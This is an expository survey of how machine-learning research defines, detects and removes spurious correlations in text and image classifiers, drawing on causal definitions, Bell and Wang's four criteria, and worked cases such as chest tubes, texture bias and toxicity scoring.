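By this criterion "excellent" is spurious, although few single words are better evidence that a reviewer liked a film. Gardner and colleagues reason that a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because context can reverse what it implies, as in "an excellent cure for insomnia". They want datasets that require a model to work out how words combine.

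They model the imbalance as a bias in data collection. A collector might draw reviews from a source where half of those containing "excellent" are positive, but reject each negative review containing the word with probability $r$. The share of positive reviews among those kept with the word is then $1/(2-r)$, which reaches 90% when $r$ is 8/9. Collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't bring the share back to 50%.

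To detect such words, they compute how far the observed share $\hat{p}$ lies from the expected share $p_0$, given $n$ occurrences:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

For "excellent" the score is 0.4 / 0.05 = 8, far too large to be chance. The score grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so a common word needs only a slight imbalance to score high. A word with 40,000 occurrences scores 4 at a share of 51%. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The test flagged a very large number of words, including "for" and "to". These correlations affect models. When they gave a model trained on SNLI a single high-scoring word, it assigned the corresponding label an average probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher than when they gave it a low-scoring word.

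Gardner and colleagues concede that whether "amazing" is spurious depends on the goal. The word is useful if the goal is only to sort film reviews accurately, but a distraction if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. They also admit that what counts as a single input feature is somewhat arbitrary. They have good reason to limit the criterion to language, because webbed feet predict "waterbird" on their own and no developer would want a bird classifier to ignore them.

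### Informative but irrelevant, and the reverse

Whether an input feature is informative about the label on its own is a separate question from whether changing the feature would change the label. Eisenstein shows this with a toy model that produces sentences like "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective, but a number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 determines how often each food appears with each sentiment.

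| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Pizza** | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| **Sushi** | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the probability that a sentence about pizza is positive is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence. "Pizza" is therefore informative, but the label is invariant to it, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense. The correlation is also fragile, because reviewers elsewhere may prefer sushi. Eisenstein remarks that reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult are much harder to imagine.

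Negation provides the reverse case. Let $\beta_+$ be the share of positive sentences that assert something good ("was delicious") instead of denying something bad ("wasn't disappointing"). Let $\beta_-$ be the share of negative sentences that assert something bad ("was disappointing") instead of denying something good ("wasn't delicious"). If both shares are 1/2, "delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in positive and negative sentences. Neither word is informative on its own, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. LEACE left this same four-point pattern untouched when the features were coordinates instead of words.

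People usually assert things more often than they deny them. If both shares are 0.9, then 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, the same figure as for "excellent" in the table. The figure for "delicious" comes from ordinary habits of speech, while the figure for "excellent" came from a collector who rejects most negative reviews containing the word, but the counts don't distinguish these two explanations.

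Eisenstein concludes that an input feature must be informative to be spurious in the causal sense, but that not every informative feature is spurious. He also concludes that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task. In his own example, it is clear whether a feature is spurious because he wrote the causal model himself.

### Counterfactual invariance

Invariance can also be a requirement on the model. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

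$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Here $Z$ is something that should not influence the prediction, and $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. In one example, a model predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will find it helpful, and $Z$ is the review's sentiment. If changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, the model is not invariant to $Z$.

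Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so they can't be used to check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that every invariant predictor must satisfy on the observed data. Which condition applies depends on how the data arose.

| How the data arose | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ | Among examples with the same label, predictions don't depend on $Z$ |
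| The text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links $Z$ and the label | $f(X) \perp Z$ | Predictions don't depend on $Z$ overall |
| The text causes the label, and both $Z$ and the label affect which examples enter the dataset | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, if the association is purely spurious | As in the first row |

These conditions are usually incompatible. Suppose 80% of romances and 30% of horror films get good ratings, and $Z$ is the genre. A perfect predictor satisfies the condition in the first row because it is right about every film. It violates the condition in the second row because it predicts good ratings for 80% of romances and 30% of horror films, and it would have to make mistakes to satisfy that condition.

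Veitch and colleagues tested how much the choice matters on Amazon reviews of clothing, where the label causes the text because reviewers write to explain their rating. They altered the words "the" and "a" in some reviews so that the spelling carried information about the rating, then fine-tuned BERT to predict the rating. When they penalized violations of the condition that matches this causal direction, switching the spelling reversed 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the other condition was 2.8%. In another experiment where the label caused the text, penalizing violations of the wrong condition made the model more sensitive to swapped sentiment words.

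Causal assumptions therefore have practical consequences. However, satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee invariance, and the definition applies only after someone has chosen $Z$. Invariance may also be undesirable. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore this extra detail, even if it is useful in every setting.

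Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious if

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z$$

where $X_Z^{\perp}$ is the part of the text that $Z$ doesn't influence. The rest of the text then adds nothing about the label once $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ are known, so an invariant model loses nothing of lasting value. In all other cases, they write, whether a dependency is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst".

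### Necessary but not sufficient

Negation words are a problem for any demand for invariance, because the right answer often depends on them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate them from irrelevant input features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example with the label $y$ would lose it if the input feature $x_i$ were different:

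$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{\text{changed}} \neq y \mid x_i \text{ present},\ Y = y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example without the input feature and without the label would get the label if someone added the input feature:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{\text{added}} = y \mid x_i \text{ absent},\ Y \neq y\big)$$

$Y_{\text{changed}}$ is the label after replacing the input feature with something else, and $Y_{\text{added}}$ is the label after adding the feature. The rest of the text stays the same in both cases. Joshi and colleagues average both probabilities over contexts and define spuriousness as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$.

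In one sentence pair like those in SNLI, the first sentence describes a differential that compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the second is "The differential will not grow". Without "not" there is no contradiction, so the word is necessary here. To estimate its sufficiency, we can add "not" to the second sentence of twenty pairs that don't contain it, ten in which the second sentence follows from the first and ten in which the two are unrelated. In an idealised case, this turns the first ten pairs into contradictions and leaves the other ten unrelated, so the PS and the spuriousness are both 0.5. For two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence, PN and PS are both 0, so the spuriousness is 1.

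Exclamation marks and the word "not" are both spurious to some degree, but a model should ignore the exclamation marks, whereas it has to use "not" together with the words around it. Joshi and colleagues show that this difference affects erasure. They used INLP to remove two signals from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT: the exclamation marks and the overlap in words between the two sentences. Overlap is often necessary for the second sentence to follow from the first, but doesn't guarantee it. Removing the punctuation signal did little harm, but by the time INLP had largely removed the overlap signal, after about 300 rounds, accuracy had dropped sharply in the group that the removal affected most.

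Balancing the training data so that overlap no longer predicted the label didn't make a linear probe worse at detecting overlap. The probe's accuracy was 90.5% before balancing and 91.5% after. This makes sense if the model still needs overlap to reach the right answer. This matters when choosing which latents to ablate, because ablating a latent for negation can destroy the model's ability to understand negated sentences, even if the model relies on negation too much.

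PN and PS are hard to measure, because a person has to read the altered examples and decide on their new labels. Both measures also depend on context. The title of another film is normally irrelevant to a review's sentiment, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Because context can override almost any word, Joshi and colleagues admit that every input feature may be spurious on a strict reading. In practice they would accept features with low spuriousness, but they give no cutoff. By their measure, a sentence like "the movie is brilliant" is hardly spurious, because adding it to a neutral review would probably make the review positive. Under the criterion of Gardner and colleagues, however, "brilliant" is spurious.

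### What the data cannot settle

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, argue that no statistic can determine which features are spurious. They trained models to predict which texts people reward, such as stories that get many upvotes or papers that win prizes, to find out how much of the prediction came from the quality of the work. They call a feature spurious if its association with the label arises through something other than that quality, such as how the texts were collected.

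Quality is unobserved, so a statistic can use only the texts, their features and their labels. Different processes can produce the same data. Suppose the upvoted stories in a dataset are longer than the others. Readers may reward the fuller plots that length allows, or they may not care about length and the researchers may have taken the upvoted stories from a source that favours long ones. If the resulting datasets are identical, every statistic has the same value for both, so no statistic can show whether length is part of what readers reward or an artefact of sampling.

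According to Spangher and colleagues, the full causal graph would show which path the association takes, but not whether that path is legitimate. That depends on what "quality" means, and they describe a position on this as "an argument rather than a statistic". Their first point applies to a single observational dataset, so a new sample or an experiment can weaken it, but this second point would remain after any number of experiments.

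They therefore built an audit that gathers evidence about each candidate feature and ends with a recorded decision.

| Stage | Example of a test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Instrument checks | Score texts whose correct scores are known | The score measures something | Whether the feature is spurious |
| 2. Channel tests | Shuffle the words of each text and score it again | The score reflects vocabulary, length or formatting | Whether these should count |
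| 3. Path tests | Compare only texts of similar length, date or source | The association disappears once a suspect property is held fixed | Whether that property is part of quality |
| 4. Interventions on data collection | Transcribe all comedy sketches again with the same software | The signal came from the transcripts | Features of the content itself |
| 5. Construct decision | Decide whether the feature belongs to the work or its circumstances | Nothing, since it is a decision and not a test | – |

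To validate the audit, Spangher and colleagues added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. They then wrote a criterion that detected the mark and gave it a legitimate-sounding name, "typographic closure after the punchline". It predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.70, which fell to 0.50 when they compared only jokes with the mark or only jokes without it. The AUCs of two genuine criteria stayed at about 0.6 in the same comparisons. The shuffling test missed the planted mark because shuffling moved it away from the end of the joke, but other tests detected it.

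The statistical stages were much less effective at flagging the spurious features that Spangher and colleagues had already listed, catching only six of the 68. The other 62 depended on the fifth stage, in which a language model judges whether a feature measures the capture, selection or context of an item instead of the quality of the work, and a second model settles disagreements. Some of the outcomes are debatable. For jokes, the spurious features include how familiar the joke already is, though a stale joke is arguably a worse joke. For public comments on proposed regulations, they include first-hand local experience, but an agency may have good reason to listen to people who live near the problem.

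The decisions also change the results. For story upvotes, the full model's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.74 as Spangher and colleagues discounted 70 declared features. They acknowledge that such corrections change what a model measures. A model corrected for length, for example, predicts which of several equally long stories readers prefer.

### Agreeing on a causal graph

A defender of causal definitions could reply that a definition only has to determine clearly which features are spurious once people agree on a causal graph, and that it doesn't have to help them find the graph. Causal definitions do this well. In the toy model, "pizza" is spurious because no arrow leads from the food to the sentiment, whatever anyone thinks of the result. Given a graph and a choice of $Z$, Veitch and colleagues prove which condition an invariant model must satisfy. Under further assumptions, they also prove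 that the best invariant model remains the best among invariant models when the spurious association changes. Whether an arrow belongs in the graph is also often a matter of fact. For example, taking a patient's X-ray at a different hospital doesn't give the patient pneumonia.

But people who agree on such facts can still disagree on the graph if they disagree on what the label stands for. In the hiring example, there is an arrow from gender to the label if the label stands for the recruiters' decision. If it stands for the applicant's ability, and the decision is only a flawed record of that ability, there is no such arrow. People can't determine by measurement which of the two the screener ought to predict.

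Researchers who define spuriousness causally also have to agree on which way the causal arrows point. Eisenstein calls this question "somewhat vexed" for text. If a label records what the writer had in mind, the label causes the text, but if it records an annotator's reaction, the text causes the label. The same pairs of texts and labels can fit both descriptions, but the condition an invariant model must satisfy may differ between the two.

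The waterbird example can be described by two causal graphs. *Navigating Shortcuts* presents one in which a bird's appearance and abilities cause both its surroundings and its label, so neither the background nor the label causes the other. But being a waterbird is also a reason for being on water, and Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset based on the label. A second graph could therefore have an arrow from label to background. The correlation would then have a direct causal explanation and would not be spurious in the statistical sense, although most people would still not want a bird classifier to rely on the background.

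Finally, they must agree on which paths a model may use. The path from enthusiasm through detail to helpfulness is causal at every step, and a developer could reasonably allow or forbid it. Two developers who disagree about a latent may therefore disagree about the graph or about which paths to permit. Drawing the graph still helps, because it separates claims that an experiment could check from claims about what the model is for.

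## Spurious as a judgement of relevance, generalisation, human likeness or harm

Few machine-learning researchers rely on a causal definition when they call a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang surveyed the literature and found four other reasons researchers give: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, it won't hold on new data, a person wouldn't use it, or it causes harm. Each is a judgement about what a model should do and depends on something people have to specify beforehand.

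### A survey of 287 papers

Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They took a random 200 of these and discarded low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those about "shortcut connections" in network design, which left 49. They added 16 frequently cited papers from the bibliographies. Both read these 65 papers independently, noted how each one justified the word "spurious", and compared their readings to agree on a list of categories. With a research assistant, they then applied the categories to the 222 usable papers among the other 513, for a final sample of 287.

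| Reason | Rule for the model | Papers | Share | What someone must specify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Use only correlations that hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% | The future data |
| Relevance | Use only correlations relevant to the task | 104 | 36% | The task |
| Harm | Use only correlations that do no harm | 80 | 28% | The harms to avoid |
| Human likeness | Use only correlations that a person would use for the task | 53 | 18% | How people do the task |
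| Formal causal definition | Use only causal correlations | 12 | 4% | The causal graph |

A paper can count under several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The survey covers what researchers write, which may differ from how they choose features to remove in practice. Many of the papers never define "spurious" and mention a reason only in passing, so the coders had to use their own judgement. The article doesn't report how often they agreed. In the second round they already had the four reasons, which makes it easier to find the same four again, although Bell and Wang were looking for others. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution. The finding that causal definitions are rare is safer, because even if the coders had missed half of them, the share would be only about 8%.

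### Relevance and the angler's fingers

A correlation is spurious by the relevance criterion if the input feature has nothing to do with the task. In image recognition, researchers usually assume that only the foreground object is relevant. Bell and Wang cite Singla and Feizi, who classed flowers as spurious for recognising insects because a flower isn't part of an insect. They also cite Ye and colleagues, who count texture as non-essential along with the background. Including texture is more debatable, since a cat's fur is as much a part of the cat as its outline.

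Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network whose answers they could trace to small patches of the picture. The network scores every class from each patch, at most 33 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, and averages the scores over all patches. For the tench, a freshwater fish and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers hold the fish up for the photograph, so a hand is a good clue to the class.

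The fingers are irrelevant if the task is to name the fish. But Bell and Wang point out that such a photograph shows a person proud of having caught a fish, and that a full description would mention the person. ImageNet allows one label per picture, and its labels include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so the fingers are irrelevant partly because of which labels were available.

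The criterion works well whenever people agree on a description of the task, as they do for a tench classifier. It is much less help with a label like "toxic comment" or "good applicant", where people disagree about that description.

### Which hospitals count

By the generalisation criterion, a correlation is spurious if it fails to hold on the data the model will meet. One way to make this exact is to choose a set $\mathcal{D}$ of data distributions, for example the patients of several hospitals, and a minimum strength $\delta > 0$. For a yes-or-no input feature $F$ and label $Y$, a positive correlation generalises over $\mathcal{D}$ if

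$$P(Y=1 \mid F=1) - P(Y=1 \mid F=0) \ge \delta \quad \text{for every } P \in \mathcal{D}$$

In the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, let $F$ be 1 for X-rays from Mount Sinai and 0 for those from the NIH. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, a difference of 33 percentage points. New patients from the same two hospitals should show about the same difference, so the correlation generalises to them. If $\mathcal{D}$ also includes a year in which both hospitals have a pneumonia rate of 5%, the difference in that year is 0 and the correlation is spurious.

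If $\mathcal{D}$ contained every conceivable distribution, every correlation would be spurious, because some distribution in the set would break it. Someone has to choose a smaller set, and Bell and Wang report that researchers rarely say which one they mean. Phrases like "natural distribution shifts" don't specify whether a classifier of photographs has to work in another city or on another continent. Bell and Wang mention a proposal to have parties with different interests, including developers and users, define the tests.

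A model's average performance in a new setting can also hide failures on some of the data. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi's team found that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6–75% of the data from a new setting.

A correlation can also hold in every hospital that developers check and still be dangerous. For example, a chest tube on an X-ray is a sign of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) because the tube is used to treat it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on X-rays from the NIH. In the test set, 80% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax showed a chest tube. The network's AUC was 0.94 for these cases but 0.77 for those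 without a tube. A treated pneumothorax is usually benign, whereas an untreated one can kill, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that classifiers did better on X-rays with tubes in both the CheXpert and NIH-CXR14 collections. Their overall performance was lower on NIH-CXR14, so the tube apparently remained a useful clue there when other things the classifiers had learned did not.

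The size of the gap varies between networks. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested probes on MedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text. On NIH-CXR14, their AUC was 0.840 with tubes and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, mostly because performance with tubes was lower and only partly because performance without them was higher.

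A defender of the generalisation criterion could include in $\mathcal{D}$ a group consisting only of untreated patients. None of them has a tube, so the tube can't help to find a collapsed lung among them, and the criterion would count it as spurious. However, the reason to single out untreated patients is that a missed diagnosis harms them most, so the choice of $\mathcal{D}$ would depend on a judgement about harm.

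### Shape, texture and human vision

Under the human-likeness criterion, a correlation is spurious if a person doing the same task wouldn't use it. Some researchers ask only that a network's answers resemble a person's, while others also want the network to reach them in a similar way. Bell and Wang argue that the stricter demand requires knowing which mental building blocks people use, and that without this knowledge almost any network could be judged either human-like or not.

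The best-known example is the use of texture to recognise objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and networks classify images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

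Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the experiment. The texture also filled the background, so the images showed more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They tested 20 people and a range of networks, including CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions.

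| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Shuffling small tiles, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts, hurt the standard ResNet-50 most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. But their comparison between cues is uneven. By their own measurements, smoothing nearly identical to that used in the experiment left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling the small tiles left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the network's accuracy on smoothed pictures may therefore come from the remaining texture. In both experiments, people relied on texture less than the standard ResNet-50 did, so the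 dispute is mostly about how large the difference is.

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) likewise stresses that such comparisons depend on the test procedure, and adds that a preference for shape is only one of many human biases. Some human biases don't help with the task. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes an experiment in which people learning new objects relied on shape even though texture was the better clue.

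Making a network more human-like can help it generalise, depending on the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. It then chose shape in 81% of cases and coped better with most kinds of image distortion. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, however, its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Texture and other local details are good clues in photographs. The network of Brendel and Bethge, which ignores how its patches are arranged, had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of the pictures. The same details are much less useful in repainted pictures, where the standard ResNet-50 managed only 16.4% by the same measure. (A mix of both kinds of training pictures, followed by further training on the originals, gave 76.7% on ordinary photographs,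 so a preference for shape need not cost accuracy.)

When human perception is the standard for calling a feature spurious, the comparison also has to be with people doing the same task. How people recognise cats in everyday photographs is weak evidence about which cues are legitimate in satellite or medical images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images depended more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did, probably because texture-like patterns are what distinguish a field from a residential area. Networks for medical images depended more on colour.

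Bell and Wang raise two further problems. Most psychological studies test people from rich Western societies, and some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. Developers of diagnostic systems also often want to outperform doctors, which may require using signs that doctors miss.

### Harm and the word "gay"

By the harm criterion, a correlation is spurious if using it harms people. Some researchers rule out any use of a protected attribute such as gender or race, while others look at the consequences. These approaches give different answers for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. 95% of its pictures of blond people show women, so networks trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. Bell and Wang note that researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although using it is unlikely to do much harm.

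The chest tube is the opposite case. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that classifiers detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than in the other, in data where men and women had chest tubes at different rates. When the rates were equal in the test set, the performance difference was no longer significant. A rule against using sex would not have caught this, because the classifiers could produce the gap using only the tube.

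The hardest examples come from toxicity detection. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a network on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and it gave harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share holds for the training data, Bayes' rule gives

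$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{“gay”}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

The word therefore raised the probability that a comment was toxic from about 10% to about 58%, so a model trained only to reduce errors will use the word to predict toxicity.

Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable, because minorities receive a large share of online abuse. That seems plausible for the correlation's direction but less so for its strength. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of such bias: the people who use a forum, the prejudices of those who label the comments, and how comments are selected for labelling. The part that comes from labelling or selection could disappear in a new dataset. Dixon and colleagues reduced the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained identity terms. The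 AUC rose modestly, from 0.952 to 0.960, on artificial sentences with such terms and barely changed on ordinary comments.

Dixon and colleagues also show that the harm from the same network and the same correlation depends on what a website does with the scores. If it deletes every comment above a certain score, its users will struggle to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". If moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish acceptable ones as they go, comments with the word will appear sooner and others later. If they publish all the reviewed comments together, there may be no unfair effect on writers.

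Ignoring identity terms can also do harm. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. These two sentences should get the same score, but "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal scores in such cases can hurt the more vulnerable group. Khani and Liang's placeholder for identity terms, for instance, let through more harmless remarks but also more abuse. Besides listing the harms, someone therefore has to weigh silencing people against exposing them to insults.

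In these examples the harm comes from errors, but an accurate correlation can also be harmful. An image generator asked for a picture of a nurse may return mostly women. Most nurses worldwide are women, so the correlation generalises well. Bell and Wang think critics could still rightly accuse such a model of reinforcing a stereotype. Its developers have to decide whether the pictures should reflect the world as it is or a less gendered one, and they can't settle that by collecting a larger or more representative sample of nurses.

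### Five cases under four criteria

The table applies the four criteria to five of these correlations. "Acceptable" means not spurious. The verdicts follow the works discussed above, except those marked with an asterisk, which are new applications of the definition to the case.

| Clue and label | Relevance | Generalisation | Human likeness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fingers for "tench"** | Spurious if the task is to name the fish | Acceptable for anglers' photographs, spurious for fish under water* | Spurious* | Acceptable* |
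| **Chest tube for pneumothorax** | Spurious* | Acceptable across two X-ray collections* | Unclear* | Spurious |
| **Texture for everyday objects** | Spurious | Acceptable for photographs, spurious for repainted pictures* | Spurious | Acceptable* |
| **"Gay" for toxic comments** | Depends on the sentence | Acceptable | Spurious if used without its context* | Depends on how the website uses the scores |
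| **Gender for blond hair** | Spurious* | Depends on the population* | Spurious* | Spurious by attribute, acceptable by consequences |

It is unclear whether using the chest tube is human-like, because a radiologist knows what the tube is for and could reasonably take it as a hint, but would still examine the lung. For blond hair, the population matters because the 95% describes photographs of celebrities, and the share may differ in other groups.

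No row has the same verdict in every column. In the chest-tube row, the criteria conflict because the correlation holds in both collections and still endangers untreated patients. In other rows, many of the differences are within a single cell. Two developers who both go by generalisation can disagree about the fingers if one expects only anglers' photographs and the other also expects pictures taken under water. Agreeing on a criterion wouldn't resolve this, since they would still have to agree on what future data to expect.

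A natural reply is that these are hard cases, and that the criteria usually agree in clear ones. The hospital marker on the chest X-rays, for example, has nothing to do with the lungs and is little help in predicting pneumonia elsewhere. A doctor wouldn't diagnose pneumonia from it, and relying on it can harm patients whose pneumonia the network misses. Bell and Wang use this case to ask which of the four faults is the real problem, but a developer who wants to repair the network doesn't need to know. Agreement is also likely because irrelevant clues often come from the way someone collected the data, so they tend to fail on data collected differently, and in medicine such failures harm people.

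The table supports the reply only in part. Texture and gender are spurious by both relevance and human likeness, and so are the fingers if the task is to name the fish. The harm criterion differs most clearly on fingers and texture, where a mistake usually matters little. But the five cases were chosen because they are difficult, so they can't show how often the criteria agree in general. Bell and Wang's counts can't show this either, because they record which reasons a paper gives, not whether the other criteria would have led to the same verdict. To find out, someone would have to draw correlations at random from real datasets, write down the task, the future data, the human standard and the harms, and then judge each correlation by all four criteria.

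## Finding and correcting spurious features in image classifiers

People can judge a feature by these criteria only after they discover that the network uses it. ImageNet has more than a million training images, too many to inspect one by one, so researchers use a program to narrow the search to a short list of candidate features. A person must then decide which candidates are spurious before a repair method can remove them.

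### Clustering explanations

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups images by which parts of them the network uses. It first computes a heatmap for every training image of a class, usually by passing the class score back from the output layer by layer. Each neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. SpRAy then links each heatmap to the few most similar ones and searches for groups with many links inside and few between them.

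The result is a set of clusters and a two-dimensional map with one point per image. If the horse pictures with a copyright tag form a separate group on this map, a person who opens a few of them will notice the tag.

In the original version, a person also had to judge from each class's results whether its clusters looked suspicious. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated this step for ImageNet. They ranked the classes by a separability score, which is high when a class's clusters are compact and far apart, and checked 103 classes by hand. Among the 20 classes with the highest scores, a higher score was a good sign of an artefact such as a watermark. Among the 20 lowest and 63 random classes, the score predicted artefacts hardly better than chance, and even a very low score didn't guarantee that a class was free of them.

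A test with known answers gave similar results. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each time colouring 20% of the images of one digit. The score was high for most of the networks that had learned to use the colour. But it was close to zero for the network trained with coloured eights, even though that network often mistook other coloured digits for eights.

Searching the activations directly, without heatmaps, can fail. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in another dataset and looked for outliers among the aeroplanes' activations. The AUC for finding the marked pictures was barely above 0.5, which is chance level. When they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and relabelled those as aeroplanes, as an attacker might, the AUC was 1.0. A marked aeroplane still has the features of an aeroplane, so its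 activation isn't unusual.

On ImageNet, the clusters revealed watermarks on garbage trucks and cartons, grey borders around mountain bikes, and mannequin heads above stoles. Other clusters were harmless. For "swimming trunks", the program ranked two clusters of ordinary swimming trunks above a third that showed male upper bodies. Anders and colleagues classed the third as an artefact because they judged it irrelevant to the class, writing that an upper body "should not indicate this class in any way".

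They also list a pattern of puzzle-piece shapes as an artefact of the class "jigsaw puzzle", which is harder to accept. The pattern recurs across pictures, which is a reason to distrust it, but they note that in many of the pictures it is the only feature that defines the class. For example, the pattern is what distinguishes a jigsaw puzzle of a panda from an ordinary picture of one.

### Splitting a class score into components

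Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, search the class score itself. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activation just before the output layer and $w_k$ the output weights for class $k$. Multiplying the two entry by entry gives a list $\psi_k(x)$, whose entries add up to the class score apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds perpendicular directions $v_l$ of length 1 that capture as much as possible of the variation in $\psi_k$ among the training images of the class. The score becomes

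$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = s_l\,\big(v_l \cdot d(x)\big)$$

where $d(x)$ is the difference between the image's $\psi_k(x)$ and the class average, and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. Suppose an image differs from the average by $(3, 1)$ and the directions are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. The first component contributes 1.4 × 2.6 = 3.64 and the second 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. Together they make 4, which is also the sum of 3 and 1, so the components account for the whole difference.

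Neuhaus and colleagues start from a uniformly grey image and change its pixels, within a fixed limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible and so see what the component responds to. In an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, so they use one trained to withstand small input changes designed to fool it. For one hummingbird component, the resulting image shows a bird feeder but no bird.

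Their network has 2,048 components per class. For each class, the program makes such pictures for the 128 components with the most variation and shows a person the ten whose pictures the network most confidently assigns to the class. This filter favours components that can trigger the class without help from the rest of the image, which are the ones Neuhaus and colleagues are looking for.

### What the labellers decide

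Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish between correlated, spurious and harmful features. An input feature is correlated with a class if it often appears together with the class object but also appears without it. It becomes spurious when the classifier learns to use it as a sign of the class. It is harmful if it alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent, whether or not the wrong prediction hurts anyone.

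The bird feeder meets all three conditions. It is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%. Classifiers label photographs of empty feeders as "hummingbird", and also photographs of bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is one of the available classes. A lake would be spurious but not harmful if it made the label "waterbird" more likely but was never enough by itself to produce it.

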